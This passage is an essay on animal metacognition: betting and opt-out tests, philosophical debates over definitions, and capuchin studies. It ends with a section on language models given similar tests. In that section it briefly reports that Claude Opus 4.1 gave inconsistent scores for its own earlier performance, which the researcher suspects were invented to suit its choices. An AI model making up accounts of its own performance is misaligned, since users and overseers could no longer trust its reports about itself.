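Nicholson and colleagues, who include Carruthers, tested this with a version of the betting task. People saw two patches and had three seconds to choose the one with more pixels or the lighter shade of blue. In the gambling task, they then clicked on a triangle or a circle. The triangle won 30 points if they had chosen the right patch and lost 30 if they had not, while the circle won or lost 10. The instructions did not mention confidence. In the confidence task, people saw the question "Are you confident?" and clicked "yes" or "no" instead of the triangle or the circle, with the same payoffs. Each task had 60 trials, and the main measure was the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

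The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 who were not autistic. Autistic people often find mindreading difficult, so they should do worse on any task that uses the same ability. The second experiment, with 160 students, created a similar difficulty artificially by having half of them listen to short phrases during the task and say which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. In the third, two new groups of 31 adults did the confidence task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the same phrases, and the other heard sentences with the words in reverse order, spoken in a neutral tone that conveyed little about the speaker's feelings.

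| Group | Gambling: average ratio | Confidence: average ratio | Gambling: average meta-d′ | Confidence: average meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, not autistic | 0.60 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Children, autistic | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Adults, no second task | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Adults, judging state of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Adults, judging sex, same phrases | Not tested | 1.02 | Not tested | 1.14 |
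| Adults, judging sex, reversed sentences | Not tested | 1.73 | Not tested | 1.43 |

The autistic children did worse on the confidence task but not reliably worse at gambling. Judging states of mind as a second task also made students' confidence judgements worse but had no reliable effect on their bets. Neither autism nor the second task reliably changed how well people judged the patches. In the first experiment, every child did both the confidence and gambling tasks, and their scores on the two were not correlated. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that confidence judgements draw on the same ability as mindreading and that gambling does not, so monkeys could bet well without representing their own minds.

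The ratio of 0.02 exaggerates the effect, because someone who barely beats chance has a d′ close to zero, and dividing by it can produce a huge positive or negative number. The average meta-d′ is more stable. It fell from 1.76 to 1.13 in the confidence task but hardly changed in the gambling task, so the main finding still holds.

The evidence that mindreading in particular caused the fall is weaker. Judging the speaker's sex from the same phrases lowered the average meta-d′ to 1.14, almost as low as in the mindreading task. People may have picked up the speakers' feelings without trying. Nicholson and colleagues used the reversed sentences to exclude this possibility. The confidence task may also be more vulnerable to distraction of any kind. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that judging states of mind may have been the more demanding task.

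The payoffs create another difficulty. If *p* is the chance of being right, choosing the triangle earns 30(2*p* − 1) points on average and choosing the circle earns 10(2*p* − 1), so the triangle is better whenever *p* is above one half. A player who wants the most points should therefore choose the circle only after noticing a probable mistake. In the confidence task, someone who is 60% sure and honestly answers "no" earns 2 points on average instead of 6. Some people may have answered the question while others played for points, in which case the two tasks would differ in more than the ability they require.

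The lack of correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in a sample of 50 a true correlation of 0.25 can easily come out as zero, and scores from only 60 trials are noisy enough to hide a stronger one. Still, an earlier study by the same group found a similar result with opting out. Autistic adults skipped trials as sensibly as other adults but judged their confidence less accurately. Carruthers had predicted this in 2014, before anyone had tested it.

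However, the prediction does not favour Carruthers over Proust. If procedural and declarative metacognition are different abilities, one can fail while the other works, as in the children who looked at the right smiley faces but chose the wrong ones. Nicholson and colleagues accept that metacognition may divide this way. The results count more against the argument from people's explanations, because they suggest that people can bet or opt out well without using the ability that lets them describe their confidence.

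### Being uncertain and knowing it

Josef Perner distinguishes between being in a state and knowing that one is in it, which explains why behaviour has not settled the dispute. Uncertainty from a weak memory is enough to make a monkey decline a test, so declining is no evidence that the monkey also knows it is uncertain.

Subias and colleagues think brain studies help, because monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex still remembered things but behaved as if they did not. The impairment separates having a memory from acting on its strength, so the researchers take it as support for procedural metacognition only. Perner could accept the finding and still ask whether a healthy monkey knows that it remembers.

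Proust objects to defining metacognition as requiring second-order states, because the definition then settles a question that research should answer. This is a fair objection about the word "metacognition", but Perner's distinction would remain even if everyone adopted Proust's definition. Researchers would still want to know which animals, if any, know that they are uncertain.

Comstock instead requires metacognition to be conscious, and would call any unconscious version simply cognition. To find out whether an animal meets this condition, Comstock proposes first training human volunteers to report exactly when they are thinking about their own thoughts. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has similarly spent weeks teaching people to note what was in their minds whenever a beeper sounded. Researchers would then look for what accompanied the moments the volunteers reported, including changes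 in their bodies and brain activity, the types of cell involved, the genes behind those cells, and a mathematical measure of how the brain integrates information. An animal that behaved metacognitively and matched this profile would probably be metacognitive in the same sense.

Nobody has such a profile yet, and it would be hard to know which parts of it mattered. Comstock mentions one candidate, the spindle neuron, a large brain cell found in people and several other animals, including great apes and elephants. If the profile required as many of these cells as people have, an animal with fewer would fail to match it, even if the cells played no part in metacognition. A match would be more persuasive than behaviour alone, but the lack of one would mean little, at least for an animal such as a jay, whose brain is built differently.

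### Where the accounts make different predictions

Carruthers and Proust give almost the same explanation of a low bet. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that an easy answer produces a good feeling, which makes a person or a monkey more willing to take risks. Proust would also say that a feeling produced by an easy answer guides the bet, but would call the feeling metacognitive. The two accounts may differ in more than terminology. If an easy answer makes the monkey more willing to take risks in general, the monkey should also be more willing to gamble on an unrelated lottery a moment later. If the feeling is tied to the answer, it should affect only the bet on that answer.

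Carruthers and Proust may also differ over curiosity. Proust asks whether a curious animal merely detects that it lacks an answer or monitors how uncertain it is. If curiosity were all-or-nothing, an ape would look only when it had no idea where the food was. Call's apes looked more often the longer they had waited, even though they still tended to look into the right tube first, which suggests a more graded state. Carruthers can allow for degrees of curiosity, but Proust would then see little reason not to call it procedural metacognition.

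Carruthers disagrees more sharply with the view that looking for information requires a belief about one's own ignorance. Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment in which people search for information while also judging their confidence in something. If the search needs second-order thought, judging confidence should disrupt it more than an equally difficult task of another kind, but they predict no difference. A clear result would be evidence mainly about people, but it would also show whether people, who are certainly capable of second-order thought, need it to do what the monkeys do.

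Perner and Comstock ask whether the animal knows its own state, or is conscious of it. They could accept any of the explanations in the first four rows below and still ask this, since they do not offer rival mechanisms.

| Account | Declining a memory test | Betting on an answer | Looking into a tube | Is this metacognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers and Williams | With no clear image of the sample, taking the test seems risky | A difficult answer feels bad, so a high bet seems risky | Curiosity about where the food is | No, because the animal does not represent its own mind |
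| Proust | A feeling of not remembering | A feeling of being right or wrong | A feeling of uncertainty that prompts a search | Yes, procedural |
| Hampton | Weak memory acts as a private cue | A private cue, unless hesitation or another public cue explains the bet | Lack of a memory acts as a cue to search | Yes, in a broad sense, and introspective if the cue is private |
| Smith and Beran | The animal monitors its memory | The animal monitors its confidence | The animal monitors whether it has the information | Yes, to a degree that remains to be found |
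| Perner | Uncertainty alone could cause it | Uncertainty alone could cause it | Not having the answer could cause it | Only if the animal knows that it is uncertain |
| Comstock | Behaviour alone cannot settle it | Behaviour alone cannot settle it | Behaviour alone cannot settle it | Only if the monitoring is conscious |

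## What an operational definition can settle

Middlebrooks and Sommer defined metacognition as bets that track decisions, and by that definition their two monkeys had it. Carruthers could accept all their results and still deny that the monkeys had metacognition. A test can therefore give consistent results across laboratories even when nobody knows what the animals that pass it have in common. People who measured temperature once faced a similar problem, and philosophers and psychologists have argued for nearly a century about what scientists should do about it.

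### One concept for each procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman took the most extreme view in 1927. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman had reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure. He came to distrust concepts that nobody could measure. A concept, he wrote, is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps a scientist takes to measure it. Length, for example, is what one gets by laying a ruler along an object. Astronomers can't lay a ruler to the moon, so they time a beam of light there and back. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, this is a different concept of length. For convenience, he let physicists use the same word if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both would work.

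Some psychologists adopted the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding, though he did not deny that hunger was also a feeling. Stanley Smith Stevens wrote that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". By that standard, the dolphin had experiences because it pressed different paddles for different tones. Bridgman rejected this view because he thought carrying out an operation was itself a private experience.

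The philosopher Carl Hempel raised the standard objection, that Bridgman's rule would produce an endless supply of concepts of length, temperature and everything else. The rule would also split metacognition into many concepts. Hampton's monkeys declined tests before the images appeared, while Brown's sometimes declined with the images in view. Kornell's monkeys bet by touching a screen and Middlebrooks's by moving their eyes. If each procedure defined its own concept, a result from one would not be evidence about the others, and there would be no point in asking whether monkeys that can bet can also decline tests.

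Taken literally, Bridgman's rule also removes the question of whether a test is valid. If metacognition just means opting out selectively, the opt-out test cannot fail to measure it, and researchers would have had no reason to test for hesitation and response competition. Bridgman later conceded that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context.

The philosopher Uljana Feest defends a more modest use of operational definitions. Chang reports that she thinks the better operationist psychologists used them to specify a concept partially and provisionally, by saying which observations they would take as signs of it. They could then revise the definition as they learned more. Researchers studying animals have done much the same, first accepting selective opting out as a sign of metacognition and later requiring more. They could not have decided that the early tests were too easy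 to pass without some idea of metacognition that was independent of the tests.

### Validity without a definition

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to check a test of a trait such as anxiety when no single result can serve as the standard. They called such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that psychologists suppose people to have and expect to show up in test results. They would not have accepted Tolman's definition as a full account of hunger. Two rats that last ate six hours ago may need different amounts of food if one has spent the time running in a wheel.

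Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This alone does not show that the questionnaire measures anxiety, because it could be measuring academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.55 with how badly they think during painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with their career plans. Of the two, only anxiety would explain all of these correlations. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. Psychologists learn what anxiety is by filling in this network, and they will not know precisely until it is complete.

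A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because when two tests of the same construct do not correlate, the problem may be with either test or with the construct. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers studying animal metacognition have been unusually thorough in ruling out other explanations for the results of individual tests, but they have done less to find out how the tests relate to one another.

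### How thermometers overruled the hand

Temperature is Cronbach and Meehl's example of how a vague concept and a poor measure can improve together. People first judged heat by touch. A column of mercury has no obvious connection to warmth, but it rose when things felt hotter, and different observers agreed on the reading. It also showed regularities that touch would have missed, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of particles, explained why the mercury expanded. By then people trusted the thermometer over touch. In winter a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one beside it, but nobody concludes that the thermometer is wrong when it gives the same reading for both.

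The process was not always smooth. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. According to Chang, Wedgwood noticed that pieces of clay shrink at very high temperatures and made a scale by assuming that they shrink in proportion to the temperature above red heat. The clay scale did not overlap with the mercury scale, so he connected them using the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of the clay one. The conversion gave his air-furnace a temperature of 21,877°F, far hotter than the surface of the sun.

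The chemist John Frederic Daniell saw that Wedgwood's figures were wrong. They put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that they melted soon after turning bright red, without the extra fuel or draught that such a temperature would need. (Silver melts at about 1,760°F.) Daniell could show the error without an agreed theory of temperature, because he knew how fires and crucibles behaved.

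Potters could use Wedgwood's clay to check whether a kiln was as hot as it had been the day before, even though his conversion to ordinary temperature was badly wrong. Researchers might likewise use an opt-out test to reliably predict which trials a monkey will fail, even if they are mistaken about how the test relates to what people call doubt.

### Hesitation

Tolman also proposed that behaviourists could define consciousness as an animal's looking or running back and forth between its options. Researchers have since observed this kind of hesitation in several experiments on metacognition. The dolphin wavered most on tones near its threshold, and *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* adds that it often did so just before it pressed the third paddle. The macaque Murph moved his joystick back and forth more on trials he then skipped.

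The same paper reports an experiment with three chimpanzees that had learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order. On test trials only two of the five appeared, and the chimpanzee had to touch the earlier one first. This is harder when the two pictures are close together in the order or come late in it. The researchers used video to count how often the animal's hand paused over a picture or changed direction before touching one. The chimpanzees wavered in these ways on about a third of the 690 trials, and all three wavered more on the harder pairs. The animals could not have learned from these trials which pairs to be wary of, because the computer treated either choice as correct.

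The chimpanzees' accuracy hardly varied with how far apart the pictures were. It was never below 79% for any of them at any separation, and was usually above 90%. Their wavering therefore revealed a difference in difficulty that their answers barely showed. But because they made few errors, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they wavered more when they were wrong, as they would have to if wavering measured confidence.

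*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes another study, in which apes hesitated most when a problem was moderately hard and answered quickly when they were very likely to fail. This would make sense if hesitation reflects a conflict between two answers, since an animal that has no idea, or is confident in a wrong answer, may feel no conflict. Hesitation would then be a poor measure of ignorance. The evidence is not strong, however, because the researchers counted grabbing both options at once as hesitation and compared the averages of different apes instead of easy and hard trials for the same ape.

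People seem to use their own hesitation as evidence of whether they are right. In 76 datasets from 4,089 people, those who took longer to answer tended to report lower confidence, though the average correlation was only −0.24. In another experiment, people were better at judging whether their answers were right if they rated their confidence after learning which button stood for which answer. By then they could feel themselves start to press one button or hesitate between two.

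Now imagine a monkey that has learned to opt out whenever it feels its hand waver, and that would have got most of those trials wrong. Whether this counts as metacognition depends on the definition:

| Definition | Does the monkey qualify? |
|---|---|
| Tolman's definition of consciousness | Yes, for wavering alone, even if it never opted out |
| Hampton's four criteria | Yes, because it opts out more when it is more likely to be wrong |
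| Use of a private cue | No, if what matters is that an onlooker can see the hand; perhaps, if what matters is that only the monkey can feel it |
| Procedural metacognition | Yes, if the wavering makes it feel unsure and it acts on the feeling |
| A belief about its own mind | Not on this evidence, because two competing urges to respond could move the hand |

Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with the word "aggressiveness". One psychologist uses it only for open attacks on other people, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test detects repressed hostility will convince the second psychologist that it measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Likewise, good evidence that wavering makes a monkey opt out would encourage Proust but disappoint a researcher looking for private cues, though neither would have misread the data.

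Some questions about wavering do not depend on the definition. The researchers who tested the chimpanzees suggest testing whether an animal is more likely to opt out or look for information after it wavers than after it merely pauses. Experiments could also test what happens when the animal cannot waver, though Hampton's macaques have already shown that they do not need this cue.

### What capuchins do

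Capuchins are useful for comparing the measures because they do well on some and badly on others. In *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009) gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse/dense task. In one version, a monkey could opt out of the hard trials near the boundary. In the other, it could earn a reward by classifying the same boxes as "middle". The capuchins used "middle" but hardly ever opted out. When the researchers matched the overall pace and rewards of the two tasks, five of the six monkeys showed the same pattern, while the sixth opted out appropriately.

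Capuchins could label middling boxes but did not opt out of them, so opting out seems to take more than labelling. This bears on the suggestion that rats and macaques use the opt-out response as a label for middling stimuli. Opting out might also require an ability to monitor one's own uncertainty, or just a willingness to give up a chance of food. When the only categories are sparse and dense, a monkey that calls a middling box "sparse" will be right about half the time, so opting out means giving up that chance. If "middle" is available, calling the box "sparse" is wrong.

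Capuchins' results on memory tests are mixed. Subias and colleagues describe two capuchins that escaped more trials after longer delays but still accepted many they were likely to fail. Only one was more accurate on the tests it chose than on forced ones. In another study, capuchins picked the task they were better at, but choosing did not reliably raise their accuracy. In Beran and Friedlein's betting experiment, most of the capuchins settled on one bet and kept making it. Capuchins have also made some confidence movements, in which they set off for a food dispenser before learning whether they were right, but less consistently than the chimpanzees.

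Capuchins often search for food more than they need to. In one experiment with four tubes, four of five capuchins searched whether or not they had seen the food go in, despite extensive search training. Paukner, Anderson and Fujita (2006) also tested five capuchins with tubes, and asked in the subtitle of *Redundant food searches by capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* whether the redundant searches were a failure of metacognition. With less training and a pair of cups on a transparent shelf, two of three capuchins looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden.

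*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) set a harder test: whether a capuchin would look for the particular thing it did not know. Nine monkeys chose between three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup had food in both compartments, and the other two had food in only one. A monkey could stand up to see into the upper compartments or crouch to see into the lower ones through the transparent stand. Depending on the trial, it had already watched the experimenter fill both levels, one or neither.

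The monkeys looked more often when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, and the researchers conclude that the monkeys could tell when they lacked information. But every monkey finished its sessions with transparent cups before seeing any opaque ones, so it may have looked more because the opaque cups were new. Comparing opaque trials with one another avoids this problem. In the first experiment, the monkeys stood up to look most often when they had not seen any of the food go in. But on the other trials they had begun peeking while the experimenter was still filling the cups, before the five seconds in which the researchers counted peeks. In a second experiment, the cups stayed too far away for the monkeys to see inside until all the food was in place. The monkeys then showed no reliable difference in how often they looked, even between trials on which they had watched all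 of the filling and trials on which they had watched none of it. With only 36 trials of each type, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

In the third experiment, sixteen monkeys had to find the one cup out of four that was open and held food. When all four cups held food and three had lids, only looking from above would help. When all were open and only one held food, the monkey had to look from below. The monkeys saw the cups beforehand, so they could have worked out which way to look, but they showed no sign of adjusting. They chose correctly on 38% of the trials in which they had looked the useful way and 34% of those in which they had not, a difference that was not reliable.

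The researchers think capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge without knowing what is missing. They argue that because the monkeys looked for lids as well as food, the monkeys were not just following a rule to search until they found something to eat. That is fair, but a capuchin that peeked whenever something new blocked its view would also behave like this.

### A weak capacity, several capacities or a taste for risk

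Hampton lists many of these studies as evidence that capuchins behave metacognitively much less readily than rhesus monkeys do. Beran, Perdue and colleagues' 2015 report of the task with six possible answers, *Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Modulate Their Use of an Uncertainty Response*, mentions a tentative division between American monkeys and the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia. But nearly all the evidence from American monkeys comes from capuchins, so it may reflect traits of capuchins more than of the whole group.

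Capuchins opted out more in that task, where a guess seldom succeeded, and tolerance of risk could explain this without any difference in monitoring. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, opting out is worth 0, and an error costs *c*, which depends on how much the animal minds it. If *p* is its chance of being right, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so the animal should opt out whenever *p* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). Here are two invented monkeys that judge their chances equally well:

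| | Cost of an error | Opts out when its chance is below | Guessing between two answers (50%) | Guessing among six answers (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monkey | 1.5 | 60% | Opts out | Opts out |
| Bold monkey | 0.5 | 33% | Answers | Opts out |

The cautious monkey behaves like a macaque and the bold one like a capuchin. Someone who measured metacognition by how often a monkey opts out in the two-answer task would conclude that only the cautious monkey had any.

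Tolerance of risk explains the other results less well. A monkey that does not mind being wrong should look into tubes less often than a cautious one, but capuchins often looked when they had no need to. In the third cup experiment, a wrong choice no longer earned any food, and the monkeys still did not look in the useful place. Tolerance of risk therefore explains, at most, why capuchins rarely opt out and perhaps why so many of them always bet high.

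If capuchins have a single, weak capacity, they should do somewhat worse than macaques on every kind of test but improve when the test is easier. If they have several capacities, a monkey that looks selectively might be no better than others at betting, and this pattern should hold when researchers test the same monkeys again. The existing results cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they come from different monkeys in different laboratories, with different rewards and amounts of training. Researchers would have to give the same capuchins all the tests, with payoffs that made monitoring worthwhile in each. Even then, a low correlation between tests might only mean that the scores were noisy. Noise may also explain why the perceptual and memory scores of the four macaques were not reliably correlated.

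The same animals should take a test of risk-taking that doesn't depend on knowledge, such as choosing between a guaranteed raisin and a lottery. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, if a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity is supposed to be independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.40 between opting out and choices in the raisin test would similarly limit how much we could learn about monitoring from opting out. A correlation between opting out and betting would be harder to interpret, because a bold monkey will both bet high and refuse to opt out.

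### What would play the part of a second thermometer

Two secondary responses that measure the same uncertainty should pick out the same trials as doubtful, just as two thermometers in the same bath should give the same reading. As a species, rhesus macaques do fairly well by this standard, since they have passed tests of declining, betting and looking. Individual macaques can do worse. Murph opted out selectively but later bet high on nearly every trial. Beran and Friedlein suggested that the monkeys fell back on a habit, in which case Murph's bets were not tracking his uncertainty.

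Agreement can also be misleading. *Operationism again*, a contribution to the debate about Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly that both read 37. The match means nothing without a concept that connects the two measurements. In animal tests, the most likely source of meaningless agreement is the difficulty that the experimenter sets. Suppose that the invented jay that responds only to the delay can both bet low and give up waiting for its reward early. It makes each response on 10% of trials after a short delay and 60% after a long one, and the two responses are otherwise unrelated. Over 100 trials of each kind, it will make both responses on about 37 trials, compared with about 25 if they were unrelated overall. The correlation is 0.27 overall but zero within either delay, so it comes entirely from the delay and is not evidence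 about the bird's memory.

Researchers should therefore look for agreement between measures across trials of equal difficulty. This is awkward with the usual tests, because an animal that declines a trial cannot then bet on it. But a monkey could bet and then wait for its reward, which would give two measures for the same answer. Brain recordings can provide another measure, and Kiani and Shadlen's recordings agreed with their monkeys' sure bets even when the dots were identical.

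Thermometers also need fixed points, such as the melting point of a pure substance. Hampton's trials with no sample come close to this, since the experimenter knows that the monkey has nothing to remember. Any measure that showed high confidence on those trials would need correcting. But the trials establish what the monkey knows, and only indirectly how it judges its own knowledge. If measures based on declining, betting, waiting and neural firing all agreed, researchers would have good reason to think they shared a common cause, an estimate of the chance of being right. Carruthers would accept that cause and call it first-order. To go further, researchers would need an account, comparable to the kinetic theory of heat, of how the brain produces the estimate and whether the brain represents the estimate as being about its own state.

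Comparing animals with people raises Wedgwood's problem. Monkeys cannot say that they are unsure, so a scale based on human reports cannot be applied to them. Betting could link the two, as silver linked mercury and clay, because people can both report their confidence and place the monkeys' bets. This is one reason Nicholson's experiments matter, despite their weaknesses. If people's bets can stay accurate while their reports get worse, we cannot infer from a monkey's good bet what it would report if it could speak. Even if bets and reports agreed perfectly in people, they might not in monkeys, just as silver's agreement with both scales did not make Wedgwood's furnace temperature right.

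The analogy with temperature may fail altogether for some researchers. Physicists could stop treating the feeling of warmth as the standard because they wanted to know about hot objects, and the feeling was only a way of finding out. Some researchers study animal metacognition in the same spirit, and they could come to trust a good behavioural measure over what people say about their own confidence. Others want to know about the feeling of doubt itself. For them, a more regular measure that no longer had anything to do with that feeling would measure something else.

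### Questions that need no settled concept

Researchers can find out whether an animal's behaviour follows its accuracy without agreeing on what metacognition is. They can also find out which cue the animal uses, by holding a cue constant or removing it. Carruthers and Proust could run these experiments together and agree on the result. The evidence so far shows that macaques' choices to decline memory tests follow their accuracy, and the cue they use is probably the strength of a memory. Capuchins' behaviour sometimes follows their accuracy, and nobody yet knows which cue they use.

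Researchers can test whether an animal uses a cue such as wavering even if they disagree about whether the cue is public or private. They can also test whether a skill carries over to a new task, how much of the available evidence an animal uses when it bets, and whether disrupting part of the brain impairs the bets but not the answers. All these results would still hold if the definition of metacognition changed. They may also help improve the definition. For instance, if looking and betting turned out to depend on different cues and parts of the brain, it might be better to have a separate word for each.

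Whether capuchins have metacognition depends on the definition. By Hampton's four criteria, there is a good case that the one monkey that opted out appropriately in Beran's second experiment has it. If metacognition requires a capuchin to represent its own ignorance, the experiments so far do not show that any capuchin has it. An operational definition can make the question answerable, but a positive answer then means only that the animal passed the test. This does little harm if researchers state which definition they are using, but it does more when a species that meets a broad definition is reported in headlines as able to think about its own thoughts.

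The question of consciousness is even harder, because no measure for animals is accepted by most researchers, even as a rough starting point. People who made the first thermometers could at least compare the mercury with what they felt. Someone studying a chimpanzee has only their own experience and other people's reports, so they have to assume that behaviour that accompanies doubt in people also accompanies it in the chimpanzee. Tolman's definition would settle the question without that assumption, because the dolphin and all three chimpanzees wavered and so would count as conscious. But we would know no more about whether being in doubt feels like anything to them.

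## Animal-style tests given to language models

Researchers give animals choices because animals cannot say that they are unsure. Language models can fluently say that they are unsure, whether or not it is true. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues, and people often write things like "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987". A model can therefore produce those words after a question about dates, even if nothing in it distinguishes the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

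Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests from animal research instead of relying on models' accounts of themselves. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, sometimes explained its choices anyway. It put its score on an earlier set of questions at 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another. Ackerman suspects that it was inventing scores to suit its choices.

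A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has four options, a researcher can often read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" before the model answers. A model that gives "B" 90% is more confident, in this sense, than one that gives it 40%. The model computes these probabilities from activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as they process the question. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations and see how the output changes, much as they might stimulate part of a monkey's brain.

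For a language model, the public cues are in the text of the question. A question about a minor footballer's middle name looks hard to anyone, so a model might opt out of it for that reason alone. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers are closer to a private cue, because an onlooker who had only the question could not see them.

### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's first test, the goal is for a model and an imaginary teammate to get as many questions right between them as possible. The model is given a record of 50 earlier questions showing how often the teammate was right, then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate. The teammate's chance of being right plays the same role as the pellet a rat or monkey gets for declining a test. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

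Ackerman had already given the models the same questions without a teammate, so could check whether they handed the ones they had got wrong to the teammate. The questions covered hard science problems and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and included versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen.

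Ackerman controlled for visible difficulty using each question's length, share of non-letter characters, topic, and either its answer type or its difficulty as rated by people. Where possible, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation is the correlation between delegating and earlier errors that remains after allowing for these controls.

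Many of the models delegated more often on questions they had earlier got wrong. But the largest partial correlation, across 17 models and four sets of questions, was 0.3, so earlier errors accounted for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in choices that the controls left unexplained. Correctness is a crude sign of confidence because some correct answers are lucky guesses. When Ackerman used how spread out a model's answer probabilities were, the partial correlation for the best model was almost 0.5.

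Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Several models also misused visible cues. For example, they delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions.

In the Delegate Game, some models hardly delegated even to a teammate that had never been wrong. As with capuchins, reluctance to opt out doesn't necessarily mean poor monitoring, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks a usable confidence signal.

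Response competition is possible here too, since the token for delegating competes with the tokens for the answers. In a further version, the model first produced only a decision to answer or delegate, and was given the question again if it had chosen to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. This design resembles the monkeys' test of order memory, but is less strict than Hampton's procedure because the question is in the model's context when it decides.

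Ackerman also tried a simpler opt-out test in which models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could pass. In this test, models' choices followed visible difficulty more closely than in the Delegate Game. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings also tended to follow visible difficulty more closely than their choices in the game did, which is a good argument for testing models through choices.

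### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other test measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, without the answer it gave, and tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to avoid an answer it cannot see. None of the opt-out experiments closely resembles this test. Ackerman took the idea from studies of planning, such as those where apes choose a tool they will need later.

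Models change some of their answers whenever the wording around a question changes, so Ackerman measured a baseline by telling them that their earlier response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers after this neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, it has covered 30 of the 80 percentage points between its baseline and a perfect score, so it scores 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

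When three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, changed their answers, they tended to switch to the option that had previously been their second choice. Random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain the pattern of changes. Ackerman concludes that they have some ability to model themselves.

A simpler process could produce the same result. The message might weaken whichever option is strongest. If the top two options have probabilities of 45% and 40%, a small reduction in the first will make the second the most likely, but if they have 90% and 5%, it will not. Models should then change their answers mostly when they were already unsure, and Ackerman found that they did. Such a process uses the model's own state, but it doesn't involve predicting what the model will say.

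### From confidence to abstaining

Ackerman's correlations do not show whether confidence causes a model to opt out. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using a four-phase design inspired by experiments in which animals chose whether to take a test. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option factual questions. Their main results are for GPT-4o, except in the third phase, which required access to a model's activations.

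In Phase 1 the model had to answer, like an animal on a forced trial. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale them until they roughly matched how often it was right.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. The researchers modelled the chance that GPT-4o would choose it as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)), with *u* = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty

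Confidence is the rescaled Phase 1 probability of the chosen answer. Difficulty is the share of 20 other runs, with the options reordered, in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. With confidence as the only predictor, β₁ was −4.87, so near that point a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

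The researchers then added measures of each question's topic, its wording, and how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. These controls correspond well to checking whether a monkey merely avoids certain stimuli.

Confidence still only loosely guided GPT-4o's choices to answer or abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, only 5.4 percentage points better than answering everything. On the questions used for rescaling, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If confidence follows a bell curve among right answers and another among wrong ones, a model whose confidence separated them that well could have answered only the 43.4% of questions it was most confident about and got about 94% of them right.

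The meaning of the fifth option is also uncertain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. GPT-4o could have treated option 5 as "none of these", which is a judgement about the question, much as the rats may have treated the opt-out response as "medium".

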